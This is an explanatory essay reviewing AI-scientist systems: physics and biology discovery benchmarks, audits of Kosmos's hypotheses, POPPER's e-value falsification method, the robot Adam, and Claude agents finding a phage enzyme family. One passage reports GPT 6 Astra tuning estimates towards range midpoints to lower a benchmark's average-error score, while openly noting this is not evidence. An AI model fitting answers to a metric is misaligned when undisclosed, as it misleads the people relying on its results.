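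Each run lasted at most four hours, while the human solutions came from whole research projects. More time might have helped, but the agents averaged only 55 to 206 calls per problem under a limit of 1,000 iterations, so many runs may have ended because the agent treated its solution as complete.

The AI judges may miss a consequence that a specialist would see, and Geng and colleagues' experts found some of their verdicts too generous. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.4 per cent when the judges could use the simulator to work out what a mechanism implies, but 22.7 per cent when they credited only insights that the agent had itself stated and deliberately tested. The higher score therefore includes implications that a capable reader could draw from the mechanism but that the agent had not found itself.

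Judging by the logs, explanations seem to be missing for several different reasons. In one of the worm problems, agents had to explain "reorientation" and "steering" signals. GPT 6 Astra reported that the simulator returned only voltages and calcium levels and that nobody had defined the two signals. It ran two simulations, asked for clarification, and reported that it had established no mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 picked neurons to stand for the signals, built a full mechanism around them, and noted that the choice was its own. Geng and colleagues count both as failures to test the worm's actual behaviour. GPT 6 Astra did give up early, but it did so because it declined to guess, not because it was fixated on accurate predictions.

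The charge of optimisation fits another geophysics problem better. The agent receives noisy records of a river's flow, generated by a model with 15 properties such as the snowmelt rate, and has to recover those properties. Some of them barely affect the record. Because the score depends on the average error, the best answer for such a property is the middle of its possible range. Both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra worked this out. GPT 6 Astra added a penalty that pulls poorly determined values towards the middle, which cut its error from 0.189 to 0.134, and wrote that this "is not evidence that a particular catchment has the midpoint property". The agents distinguished the values that the data supported from those it did not, but the scoring rewarded them for reporting both.

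A problem about vision is closer to the ad hoc patches in earlier examples. Claude Fable 5.1 drew the pictures of objects to show to a simulated brain, and also rated how natural or alive each object seems. The agent acknowledged in its report that a model predicting the brain's responses from these ratings may only be recovering a pattern that the agent drew into the pictures. The test was therefore not independent of the hypothesis, even though the predictions were for new objects.

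### Where law and forecast part

Wiemann and colleagues wrote the laws of the 22 simulated worlds in DiscoverPhysics, which came out in May 2026, so nobody has to rely on earlier human solutions. An agent has up to 16 rounds to release particles and watch them move. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the particles' paths. The agent passes only if the program's squared error on held-out paths is below a tenth of their variance and an AI judge gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on an expert's marking scheme.

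Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average explanation score, 0.61, with a typical error of 0.01. GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, with a typical error of only 0.002. Over five attempts, Claude passed 50 per cent of the worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent. The difference between 0.61 and 0.59 is within the statistical uncertainty, so it doesn't show that Claude explained better. The effect of extra rounds is more informative. When GPT-5.5 was allowed more than four, its error kept falling, but its explanations did not improve significantly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released several stronger models.

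Some runs passed the prediction test without identifying the correct law, and others identified the law but failed the test. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs did the latter. One held-out particle passed straight through the centre, where the force becomes infinite, and the programs handled this badly, with one sending the particle 252 units away. Anyone who judged these posits by their predictions would have rejected a true law because of a numerical error.

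The opposite case is less clear than it looks. In another world, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 predicted the paths almost perfectly with an inverse-square force, but the judge gave its explanation 0.5 because it had missed the "fractional" operator that generates the force. In two dimensions, a fractional operator with exponent $\alpha$ produces a force

$$F\propto\frac{1}{r^{\,3-2\alpha}},$$

which is exactly inverse-square if $\alpha=\tfrac12$. In that case the constant in front should be $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$, and Qwen3.5 fitted 0.170. Its law may well have been right, and the judge may have marked it down for not deriving the law from the operator. A low explanation score can thus mean that a posit is false, or only that nobody has connected it to a deeper principle, which was also the position of Planck's formula in 1900.

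When a world contained hidden matter, both scores were usually low. In one such world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones, but the two best models did not propose them in any of their ten combined runs. GPT-5.5 either added a force pulling everything towards the centre or prescribed orbits for the visible particles. Claude Opus 4.7 made the visible particles pull harder. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce. A much smaller discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus had led astronomers to look for a planet, but Claude attributed this one to noise and chaotic motion.

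### Correct and supported

DiscoverPhysics and EurekaBench both tell the agent to look for a law or mechanism. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave no such instruction in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* In October 2026 they put twelve language models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, and asked them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law was altered. In one room, for example, heavier objects fell more slowly. A single AI judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, then decided separately whether each report was correct and whether it was supported. A report is correct if it identifies the altered law, including when it applies and to what. It is supported if the recorded experiments justify every claim in it. A report counts as a discovery only if it is both correct and supported.

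The percentages that Yang and colleagues give correspond to these numbers of runs in the altered rooms:

| Model | Runs | Correct | Supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 42 | 8 | 41 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 42 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nine others together | 378 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

GPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the right law about equally often, but only GPT 6 Astra made discoveries. Claude's correct laws weren't necessarily lucky guesses, because a single overconfident claim is enough to fail a whole report. Claude also explored for about twice as many turns, so it probably had more to overstate. A report that claims little is also fairly easy to support. In one room, GPT 6 Astra's report was supported but incomplete. It showed that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but not how the attraction changes with distance or whether it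 applies to other red balls.

Meeting both requirements is much harder, and one of GPT 6 Astra's successes shows what it involves. A red and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses: either the balls exchange colours, or each collision flips a ball from one colour to the other. The agent then made two red balls collide, which should leave both red if balls exchange colours but turn both blue if collisions flip them. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

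The ordinary room tested for the opposite error. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this room because they claimed an altered law that didn't exist or explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash noticed that a ball rolled farther on a grey tile and proposed that the tile had less friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving when the agent pushed it. Starting the ball from rest would have exposed the mistake.

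### Whether training is to blame

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, had argued in May that such failures are inherent in how companies train and deploy language models, and that larger models and better tools won't fix them. They give four reasons. AI steers research towards problems with a number to optimise. Scientific papers leave out failed experiments and unwritten laboratory skills, so models can't learn from them. Training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus. And most benchmarks reward single predictions, without physical experiments to correct the model. They also cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs and revised a refuted belief in only 26 per cent.

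They support the claim about consensus with their own experiment, in which they gave twelve models 102 research papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. For papers on materials, asking ten models once instead of one model ten times raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. The experiment compares finished models, so it doesn't establish which stage of training made them alike.

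Some of the benchmark results fit this account. In one DiscoverPhysics world, the particles belong to three hidden kinds with different strengths, one of them repulsive. All ten runs by models from two companies submitted a law with the same strength for every particle, and in two of them the agent had found signs of the differences but discarded them as overfitting. In the free-exploration study, GPT 6 Astra stopped after about 40 turns whether it had 100 or 500 available, and it made no more discoveries with the higher limit.

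Other results count against the claim that the failures are built in. Anthropic's three models in EurekaBench ran in the same agent software. The insight score rose from 26.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36.2 for Opus 5 and 42.4 for Fable 5.1, while prediction improved by less than five points. In DiscoverPhysics, the share of worlds passed in five attempts rose from 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 36.4 for GPT-5.5. These gains came from the kind of system that Bisht and colleagues consider unsuited to the task. The gains don't prove that scale is enough, since a company can also change its training methods between versions.

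Agents can also run the sort of test that Bisht and colleagues say they tend to neglect. In a EurekaBench problem about fusion plasmas, GPT 6 Astra tested whether pressure at the edge creates a barrier that holds in heat. If it does, doubling either density or temperature should have the same effect, because pressure is proportional to their product. Only doubling the temperature produced a barrier, so the agent rejected the explanation.

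It is harder to say which side the effect of hints supports. Telling GPT 6 Astra that a room might have unusual laws, and giving it a clue, raised its discovery rate from 17 to 29 per cent. Nobody retrained the model, so some of the failures must come from how people use it. But Bisht and colleagues also argue that present systems depend on humans to choose the question, and both this result and the EurekaBench result with advance questions are consistent with that. The three benchmarks do not test Bisht and colleagues' argument about physical experiments, because the agents worked entirely on computers.

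## Kosmos and POPPER: trying to refute AI hypotheses with data

Geng and colleagues could compare an agent's explanation with human research on the same problem. Scientists who give an AI scientist a new data set usually can't, so they need another way to find out whether its hypotheses are wrong. Edison Scientific released one such system, Kosmos, in November 2025. A scientist supplies a data set and a broad objective. Kosmos then runs agents for up to 12 hours to analyse the data or search the literature. It uses a shared record of their results to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. The run ends with three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis.

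### Kosmos's accuracy figures

Mitchener and colleagues asked specialists to check 102 statements from three reports, without showing them Kosmos's code or citations. The percentages they give correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Synthesis statements interpret the results, so a posit would normally appear there. There are only 19 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. Mitchener and colleagues think the low score probably comes from Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) add in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, that the system is more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs.

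The figure for data analysis should also be read with care. A specialist marked a data analysis statement as supported if a separate analysis gave the same result. A matching result shows that Kosmos calculated a correlation correctly, but not that the correlation means anything.

One of Kosmos's reported discoveries shows the difference. Kosmos used genetic data to look for blood proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle, and its strongest candidate was SOD2, a protective protein. This association was reproducible, since human researchers who analysed the same data also ranked SOD2 first. To explain it, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, attaches and regulates SOD2. This mechanism had little support, because the standard databases predict no miR-222 site at that position.

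Another discovery has better support. Kosmos found that, as mice age, the genes for flippases become less active in neurons in a vulnerable part of the brain. Flippases are enzymes that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. Kosmos proposed that the molecule then appears on the outside, where it acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Mitchener and colleagues found the same changes in gene activity in mouse data from another research group, which independently tested that part of the hypothesis. But none of these data sets measured the signal on the cells' surface, so its appearance there remained a posit.

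### An audit with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. For each one, they rebuilt the analysis and then repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of Kosmos's. The second hypothesis named two genes, so it takes up two rows:

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random alternatives that did at least as well | Verdict |
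|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA-damage genes before radiation predicts how strongly cells switch on the genes controlled by p53, a protective protein | 4 human cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% of five-gene sets | Refuted |
| The activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% of genes | Not supported |
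| The activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% of genes | Supported |
| The average activity of 12 genes predicts recurrence after radiotherapy and hormone treatment | 248 prostate cancer patients | Concordance index 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.66% of 12-gene sets on the index; 37.4% on the hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

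"Refuted" is too strong for the p53 hypothesis. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of those (75 per cent) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the share that the random genes produced. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8 per cent of the time, so no result from these data could have passed the usual 5 per cent standard. Kosmos had no good reason to propose the relation from this data set, but the data can't rule it out.

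CDO1 did much better, although a rate of 0.39 per cent still means that nearly 80 of 20,000 genes would match it. If Kosmos chose CDO1 by scanning every gene in the same data, a correlation this strong was almost certain to turn up. Kosmos also called CDO1 an upstream regulator, meaning it helps cause the response. But the group of genes that CDO1 predicts is especially prominent in one subtype of breast cancer, so CDO1's activity may only indicate which subtype a cell line belongs to.

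The prostate result depends on which measure one trusts. The concordance index is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher score relapses first, and guessing gives 0.5. The hazard ratio is the factor by which a one-unit increase in the score multiplies the risk of recurrence. Nusrat and Nusrat write in their abstract that the signature does not capture a prognostic signal, but in their results that it has a genuine one. The second reading seems better, because the hazard ratio, unlike the concordance index, depends on how much the score varies. If a random set's average hardly changes from patient to patient, one unit is a very large step, and the ratio can be large even when the set predicts poorly.

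The comparison may still favour Kosmos, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the data that Kosmos had analysed, and the random sets had not been picked to fit those patients. If Kosmos used the patients' outcomes to choose its 12 genes, it would be fairer to compare them with the best set that the same search finds after the outcomes are shuffled among the patients. Testing the genes on a different group of patients would be better still. Kosmos could not fetch outside data for such a test in 2025, but Yiu and Mitchener announced in *Expanding Kosmos' Data Access Capabilities* (January 2026) that it now can. Edison Scientific has also replaced the hand-made tools of what it calls "Legacy Kosmos" with agents that write their own code, so the accuracy figures and the audit both describe an older system.

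### Random genes that predict survival

Comparing a signature with random genes matters even when the signature has a small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no association. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) reports that a signature other researchers had derived from the blood cells of people who laughed after a meal predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients, as did a signature of social defeat in mice.

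Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90 per cent of random sets with more than 100 genes predicted survival at the 5 per cent level.

Cell division explained the result. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and more than half of the genes that Venet and colleagues examined rise or fall with the rate of division, so almost any large set of genes indirectly measures how fast the tumour is growing. When they adjusted the data for this rate, the published signatures lost nearly all their association with survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough, because so many other genes also vary with the rate of division. They compare the problem to finding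 that people live longer in countries with more television sets, which is true because those countries are richer.

Researchers had often used such signatures as evidence for a mechanism. For example, they would derive a signature of stem cells, show that it predicted survival, and conclude that stem cells matter in human breast cancer. But the signature would probably have predicted survival even if stem cells had nothing to do with the disease. It may help a doctor forecast survival, but it is no better evidence for the mechanism than the laughter signature.

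*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* (Shimoni, 2018) repeated the comparison in 34 cancer data sets. Random sets predicted survival more often than expected in 17 of them, and adjusting for cell division removed the excess in only two of those 17. Shimoni suspects that many data sets mix several subtypes of a disease. In one that combined two kinds of brain tumour, 99 per cent of random 64-gene sets predicted survival. The prostate data showed no excess, although information on survival was sparse. These results give little support to Nusrat and Nusrat's suggestion that Kosmos's prostate signature probably reflects cell division. Because the results vary between data sets, it also makes sense to draw the random genes from the same patients as the signature, as Nusrat and Nusrat did.

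### POPPER and e-values

Nusrat and Nusrat designed each comparison themselves, which would be slow for a system that produces dozens of hypotheses a day. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, automate the work with a system called POPPER. Given a hypothesis, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of the immune-signalling molecule interleukin-2, POPPER tries to refute the corresponding null hypothesis, that ZAP70 does not regulate it. The system repeats four steps:

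1. A design agent proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that the activity of ZAP70 is unrelated to that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, rejects the proposal if it has too little to do with the hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches a threshold, and otherwise continues until it runs out of tests.

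An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from data, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain it as the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so a gambler who keeps winning has evidence against the hypothesis.

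Suppose three tests give e-values of 3, 0.8 and 10. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything each time has 3 dollars after the first test, 2.40 after the second and 24 after the third. The threshold for a 5 per cent error rate is $1/0.05=20$, so POPPER would accept the hypothesis.

The threshold works because of a simple fact about averages. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth $E$ never rises above the starting dollar. If $E$ reached 20 more than one time in 20, those occasions alone would bring its average above $20\times\tfrac1{20}=1$, which is impossible. In general, for an error rate $\alpha$,

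$$P(E\ge 1/\alpha)\le\alpha .$$

The gambler may use earlier results to choose each bet and may stop when ahead, because neither can make a series of unfavourable bets profitable. But a researcher who runs ordinary tests until one gives a p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive.

The gambler must, however, place each bet before seeing the outcome, so POPPER's design agent sees the names and descriptions of a database's columns but none of the values. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measures what happens without such a rule. Eleven language models searched for the best way to analyse experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When they could see all the data during the search, 9.6 to 12.5 per cent of their results were false positives, rather than the expected 5 per cent. When they had to commit to each analysis before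 the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9 per cent.

POPPER's conversion from a p-value to an e-value, with the setting that its published example implies, is

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of $e$ is $\int_0^1 dp/(2\sqrt p)=1$, as required. The e-values 3, 0.8 and 10 correspond to p-values of about 0.028, 0.39 and 0.0025. A single test needs a p-value as low as 0.000625 to reach an e-value of 20. CDO1's p-value of 0.0039 becomes an e-value of 8, which is below even the threshold of 10 for a 10 per cent error rate.

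Huang and colleagues used that threshold for ZAP70. POPPER first looked for physical interactions between ZAP70's protein and the proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway and found nothing ($p=1$), which reduced the product to 0.5. The second test, of gene activity across tissues, gave $p=0.0088$ and raised the product to 2.67. POPPER could not complete the third test. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits with $p=0.00047$, which brought the reported total to 30.78. The values from the three completed tests multiply to about twice that, so POPPER seems to have cautiously counted the unfinished test as another $p=1$.

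### Error rates and human experts

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published hypotheses across six fields from the DiscoveryBench benchmark, and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune molecules interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the data columns so that no relation remained. The target error rate was 10 per cent.

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
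|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same, without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| The same, combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody stops early because of the results. Its high error rates suggest that the e-values help reduce errors. The relevance checker matters just as much for the immune hypotheses, because the mathematical guarantee applies only if each test really follows from the null hypothesis.

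The guarantee also requires valid p-values, which depend on the language model. The results in the table come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Current models are far more capable, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an example where GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a data set, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a false discovery.

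Nine computational biologists, most of them experienced in analysing genetic data, tested some of the same interleukin-2 hypotheses as POPPER. POPPER finished 9.7 times as fast as the experts and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in error rate or in the share of true hypotheses accepted, but the study had only nine true and nine false hypotheses. A method that wrongly accepts 30 per cent of false hypotheses would still accept at most one of nine about a fifth of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that POPPER saves time, but only weak evidence that it is as reliable as the experts.

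Even with a low error rate, most of the hypotheses POPPER accepts can be false. Suppose an AI scientist submits 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. If POPPER accepts 60 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, it will accept 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a procedure that uses e-values to limit the share of false hypotheses among those accepted, but they have not yet tested it with POPPER.

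### Rejecting "no relation"

Shuffling the columns destroys every relation in the data, so Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER finds a relation where none exists, but not how often it accepts the wrong explanation of a real one. The second mistake is more likely with a posit that an AI scientist proposed after looking at data, since something in the data usually prompted it.

The ZAP70 tests show how this could happen. Interleukin-2 comes mainly from T cells, a type of white blood cell, so any gene that is active mostly in T cells will tend to be active in the same tissues, whether or not it regulates interleukin-2. The correlation therefore doesn't contradict the claim that ZAP70 has no regulatory role, which violates POPPER's assumption that the tested statement follows from the null hypothesis. Multiplying e-values doesn't help if several tests share this weakness. Three tests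 that each pick up the same T-cell pattern with an e-value of 3 give a product of 27, which passes the 5 per cent threshold.

Even a valid e-value can count against the null hypothesis without favouring a particular alternative. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a file that supposedly records fair coin tosses. If a zip program can shorten the file by 10 bits, the e-value is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, which is strong evidence that the tosses were not fair and independent. But this doesn't show that the zip program's rules describe how the file was produced.

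The design agent's choices also determine how hard the tests are. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses, but POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis. When a prediction of the favoured hypothesis fails completely, as it did in the first ZAP70 test, the product is only halved. This is reasonable for ZAP70, because a gene can regulate a molecule without its protein touching the pathway directly. But an agent that tends to choose easy predictions can make up for several failures with one success. POPPER also labels a hypothesis false if the product stays below the threshold. Chugg and colleagues warn that a small e-value need not support the null hypothesis, since a badly chosen bet loses money whether or not the null is true.

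The relevance checker is a limited safeguard against poor choices. It rated about 84 per cent of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters gave 77 per cent that rating. The analysis can also go wrong even when the proposal is sound. For a gene called RAB39A, the design agent proposed testing whether nearby genetic variants affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. The p-value was tiny, and POPPER accepted a false hypothesis. Among 128 failed runs, the most common problems were misinterpreting a p-value (36 per cent) and choosing ineffective tests (28 per cent).

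The same framework could repair some of this. The design agent could test whether ZAP70 is more closely related to interleukin-2 than random genes equally active in T cells are. This would be Nusrat and Nusrat's comparison with better-chosen rivals, and a gene that only marks T cells would usually fail it. Other rival explanations would remain, such as a third gene that controls both. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) credits POPPER with turning agents from telling a story to scrutinising it, but objects that the system has so far run only on static databases. Huang and colleagues themselves relied on an intervention to decide which interleukin-2 hypotheses to count as true. They used a CRISPR screen, in which researchers altered individual genes in cells and measured the effect.

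## Adam and the Claude agents: posits taken to the laboratory

The robot Adam, an AI scientist that preceded POPPER, ran its own laboratory experiments, whereas POPPER only analysed databases. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes how Adam, built at Aberystwyth University, proposed which yeast genes encode certain enzymes and then grew yeast without those genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a large group of Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses. The agents searched far more data than Adam did, but nobody has yet reported testing their main hypothesis by removing or isolating the parts involved.

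### Genes for orphan enzymes

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a cell builds them from instructions in its genes. Biochemists can often tell that yeast has enzymes for certain reactions without knowing which genes they come from. They call these orphan enzymes. Each of Adam's hypotheses linked an orphan enzyme to a particular yeast gene.

To find candidates, Adam looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. It then used a logical model of yeast's metabolism to work out what each hypothesis implied. If the hypothesis is right, a strain without the gene should make less of the enzyme's product. Adding that product, or something the cell makes from it, should therefore help this strain more than it helps normal yeast. Adam grew strains, each lacking one gene, in chosen mixtures of nutrients and tracked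 their growth by how cloudy the liquid became.

Slow growth by itself would prove little, because losing a gene can slow yeast down for many reasons, and an added nutrient might help any yeast. Adam therefore grew both the altered strain ($d$) and normal yeast ($n$), with the added substance ($+$) and without it ($0$). In simplified form, where $g$ is the growth rate, the hypothesis predicts that the following quantity is above zero:

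$$I=(g_{d,+}-g_{d,0})-(g_{n,+}-g_{n,0}).$$

Suppose the substance raises normal yeast's growth rate from 0.40 to 0.42 per hour and the altered strain's from 0.34 to 0.41. Then $I=0.07-0.02=0.05$. If the missing gene had only made the strain generally weak, the substance would have helped both about equally, and $I$ would have been close to zero.

Adam's designer, Ross King, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the robot selected experiments that would discriminate between competing hypotheses, then revised the hypotheses' probabilities. With four equally probable hypotheses, an experiment for which two predict slow growth and two predict normal growth would eliminate two with either result, whereas slow growth would eliminate none if all four predicted it. King, Whelan and colleagues had tested this strategy in 2004 on genes whose functions were already known. It cost a third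 as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

### Twelve hypotheses and three purified proteins

In the 2009 study, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. It recorded more than 6.6 million measurements, which formed 26,495 growth curves. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed at the 5 per cent level. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance.

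A pass meant that removing the gene changed growth in the predicted way, which is still indirect evidence. The gene might instead encode a protein that switches the real enzyme on. King and colleagues therefore tested one group of hypotheses by hand. Adam had linked three genes to an enzyme that moves an amino group from one molecule to another, a step in how fungi make the amino acid lysine. The team purified each gene's protein and mixed it with the reaction's starting materials, and all three proteins carried out the reaction. Since the tube contained nothing else from the cell, the proteins could not have been switching on another enzyme.

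The enzyme may have remained an orphan because it has three genes. If three proteins can do the same job, removing one barely slows the yeast, and a biologist looking for a dramatic effect would miss it.

The test-tube result also has a limitation, because a protein that can carry out a reaction may do little of it inside the cell. One of the three proteins, now called Aro8, works on several amino acids, as Bulfer, Brunzelle and Trievel noted in a 2013 study of its structure. The growth experiments partly address this limitation because they measured what happens in living yeast. The two methods have complementary strengths and are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

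King and colleagues also searched the literature and found strong earlier evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated some known enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. The earlier evidence counted against any claim of novelty for those six, but it was good evidence for the method, since Adam had reached the published answers without using them.

### Why intervention is stronger than fit

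When an experimenter decides which yeast has one of the three genes, another factor, such as a shortage of food, can't explain the difference between the strains. If someone had only noticed that the gene is more active when yeast makes more lysine, such a factor could control both the gene's activity and lysine production. The hypothesis also has no constant that Adam could have adjusted to fit the result if the purified proteins had done nothing.

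Kosmos's account of ageing neurons lacks this sort of evidence. But interventions don't test everything. In UNSATZ's simulated worlds, many models predicted interventions well but failed on longer runs. Removing a gene shows that the gene matters for a reaction, but not how fast the reaction goes in a starving cell.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a much bolder claim for intervention in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He had heard about an experiment in which physicists looked for unusual electric charges on a tiny ball of niobium and changed the ball's charge by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". Theories about electrons may change, but people who can reliably use electrons to produce effects in something else have good reason to believe that electrons exist. On this view, measuring a posited thing is weaker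 evidence that it exists than using it as a tool.

A standard objection, made by David Resnik among others, is that nobody can know they are spraying electrons without relying on a theory of electrons. Joseph Priestley ran into this problem in 1783 when he heated a lead compound in "inflammable air", which he took to be phlogiston. The gas disappeared and metallic lead formed, as he expected from the theory that lead consists of the compound plus phlogiston. He could repeat the procedure, and it produced a useful metal. But the gas was hydrogen, which had taken oxygen out of the compound, so Priestley had manipulated a real substance while misidentifying it.

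Successful manipulation shows that something is there, but our description of it has to be tested separately. This objection applies less to Adam's experiments than to Priestley's, because nobody doubted that the genes existed or that the robot's strains lacked them. The open question was what the genes do, and experiments on the purified proteins tested that directly.

### What the Claude agents found

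Anthropic studied bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Some phages carry a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In bacteria, these enzymes often work with a partner protein and a piece of RNA encoded nearby. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology group and reported that Claude had "autonomously" discovered a system of this general kind.

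In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and four colleagues, all at Anthropic, describe how they asked agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the preprint's main figures. The often-quoted figure of 950 agents refers to 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, in which one agent carried out each task and another reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

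While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, which came from a jumbo phage (one with an exceptionally large genome). The new finding, according to Anthropic, is the combination of the enzyme's gene, a partner gene next to it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Yoon and colleagues call the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

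The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. A CRISPR array stores short sequences from viruses. The bacterium copies them into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to matching DNA. ART arrays have none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays, so they are not just another CRISPR system.

### The pattern and the posit

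Anyone with the sequence can count the repeats, so they are not a posit. Yoon and colleagues do posit a mechanism, writing that their results suggest a reverse transcriptase "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs", which would mean that the enzyme, the partner and the array work together.

After the search, human scientists in Anthropic's laboratory found that phage machinery or its host reads the array out as a set of distinct short RNAs. In published measurements from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the team also found that the short RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. These measurements already existed and came from a different source, so they provide a modest independent test of whether the array is active.

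The 8 per cent is more than expected from the array's length. Jumbo phages have genomes of at least 200,000 letters, so 21 repeats of about 200 letters each would occupy at most about 2 per cent of the genome. If the phage copied its whole genome evenly, the array would produce the same share of the RNA. But phages switch on different genes at different stages of infection, so many ordinary stretches of DNA probably exceed the share expected from their length at some point.

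| Claim about ART | Evidence reported so far |
|---|---|
| The repeats and the partner gene lie beside the enzyme's gene | DNA sequences |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests; published data from one phage |
| The enzyme is active | None |
| The enzyme works on the short RNAs | None |
| The partner gene contributes to the system | Its position beside the enzyme's gene |
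| The system does something useful for the phage | None; its function is unknown |

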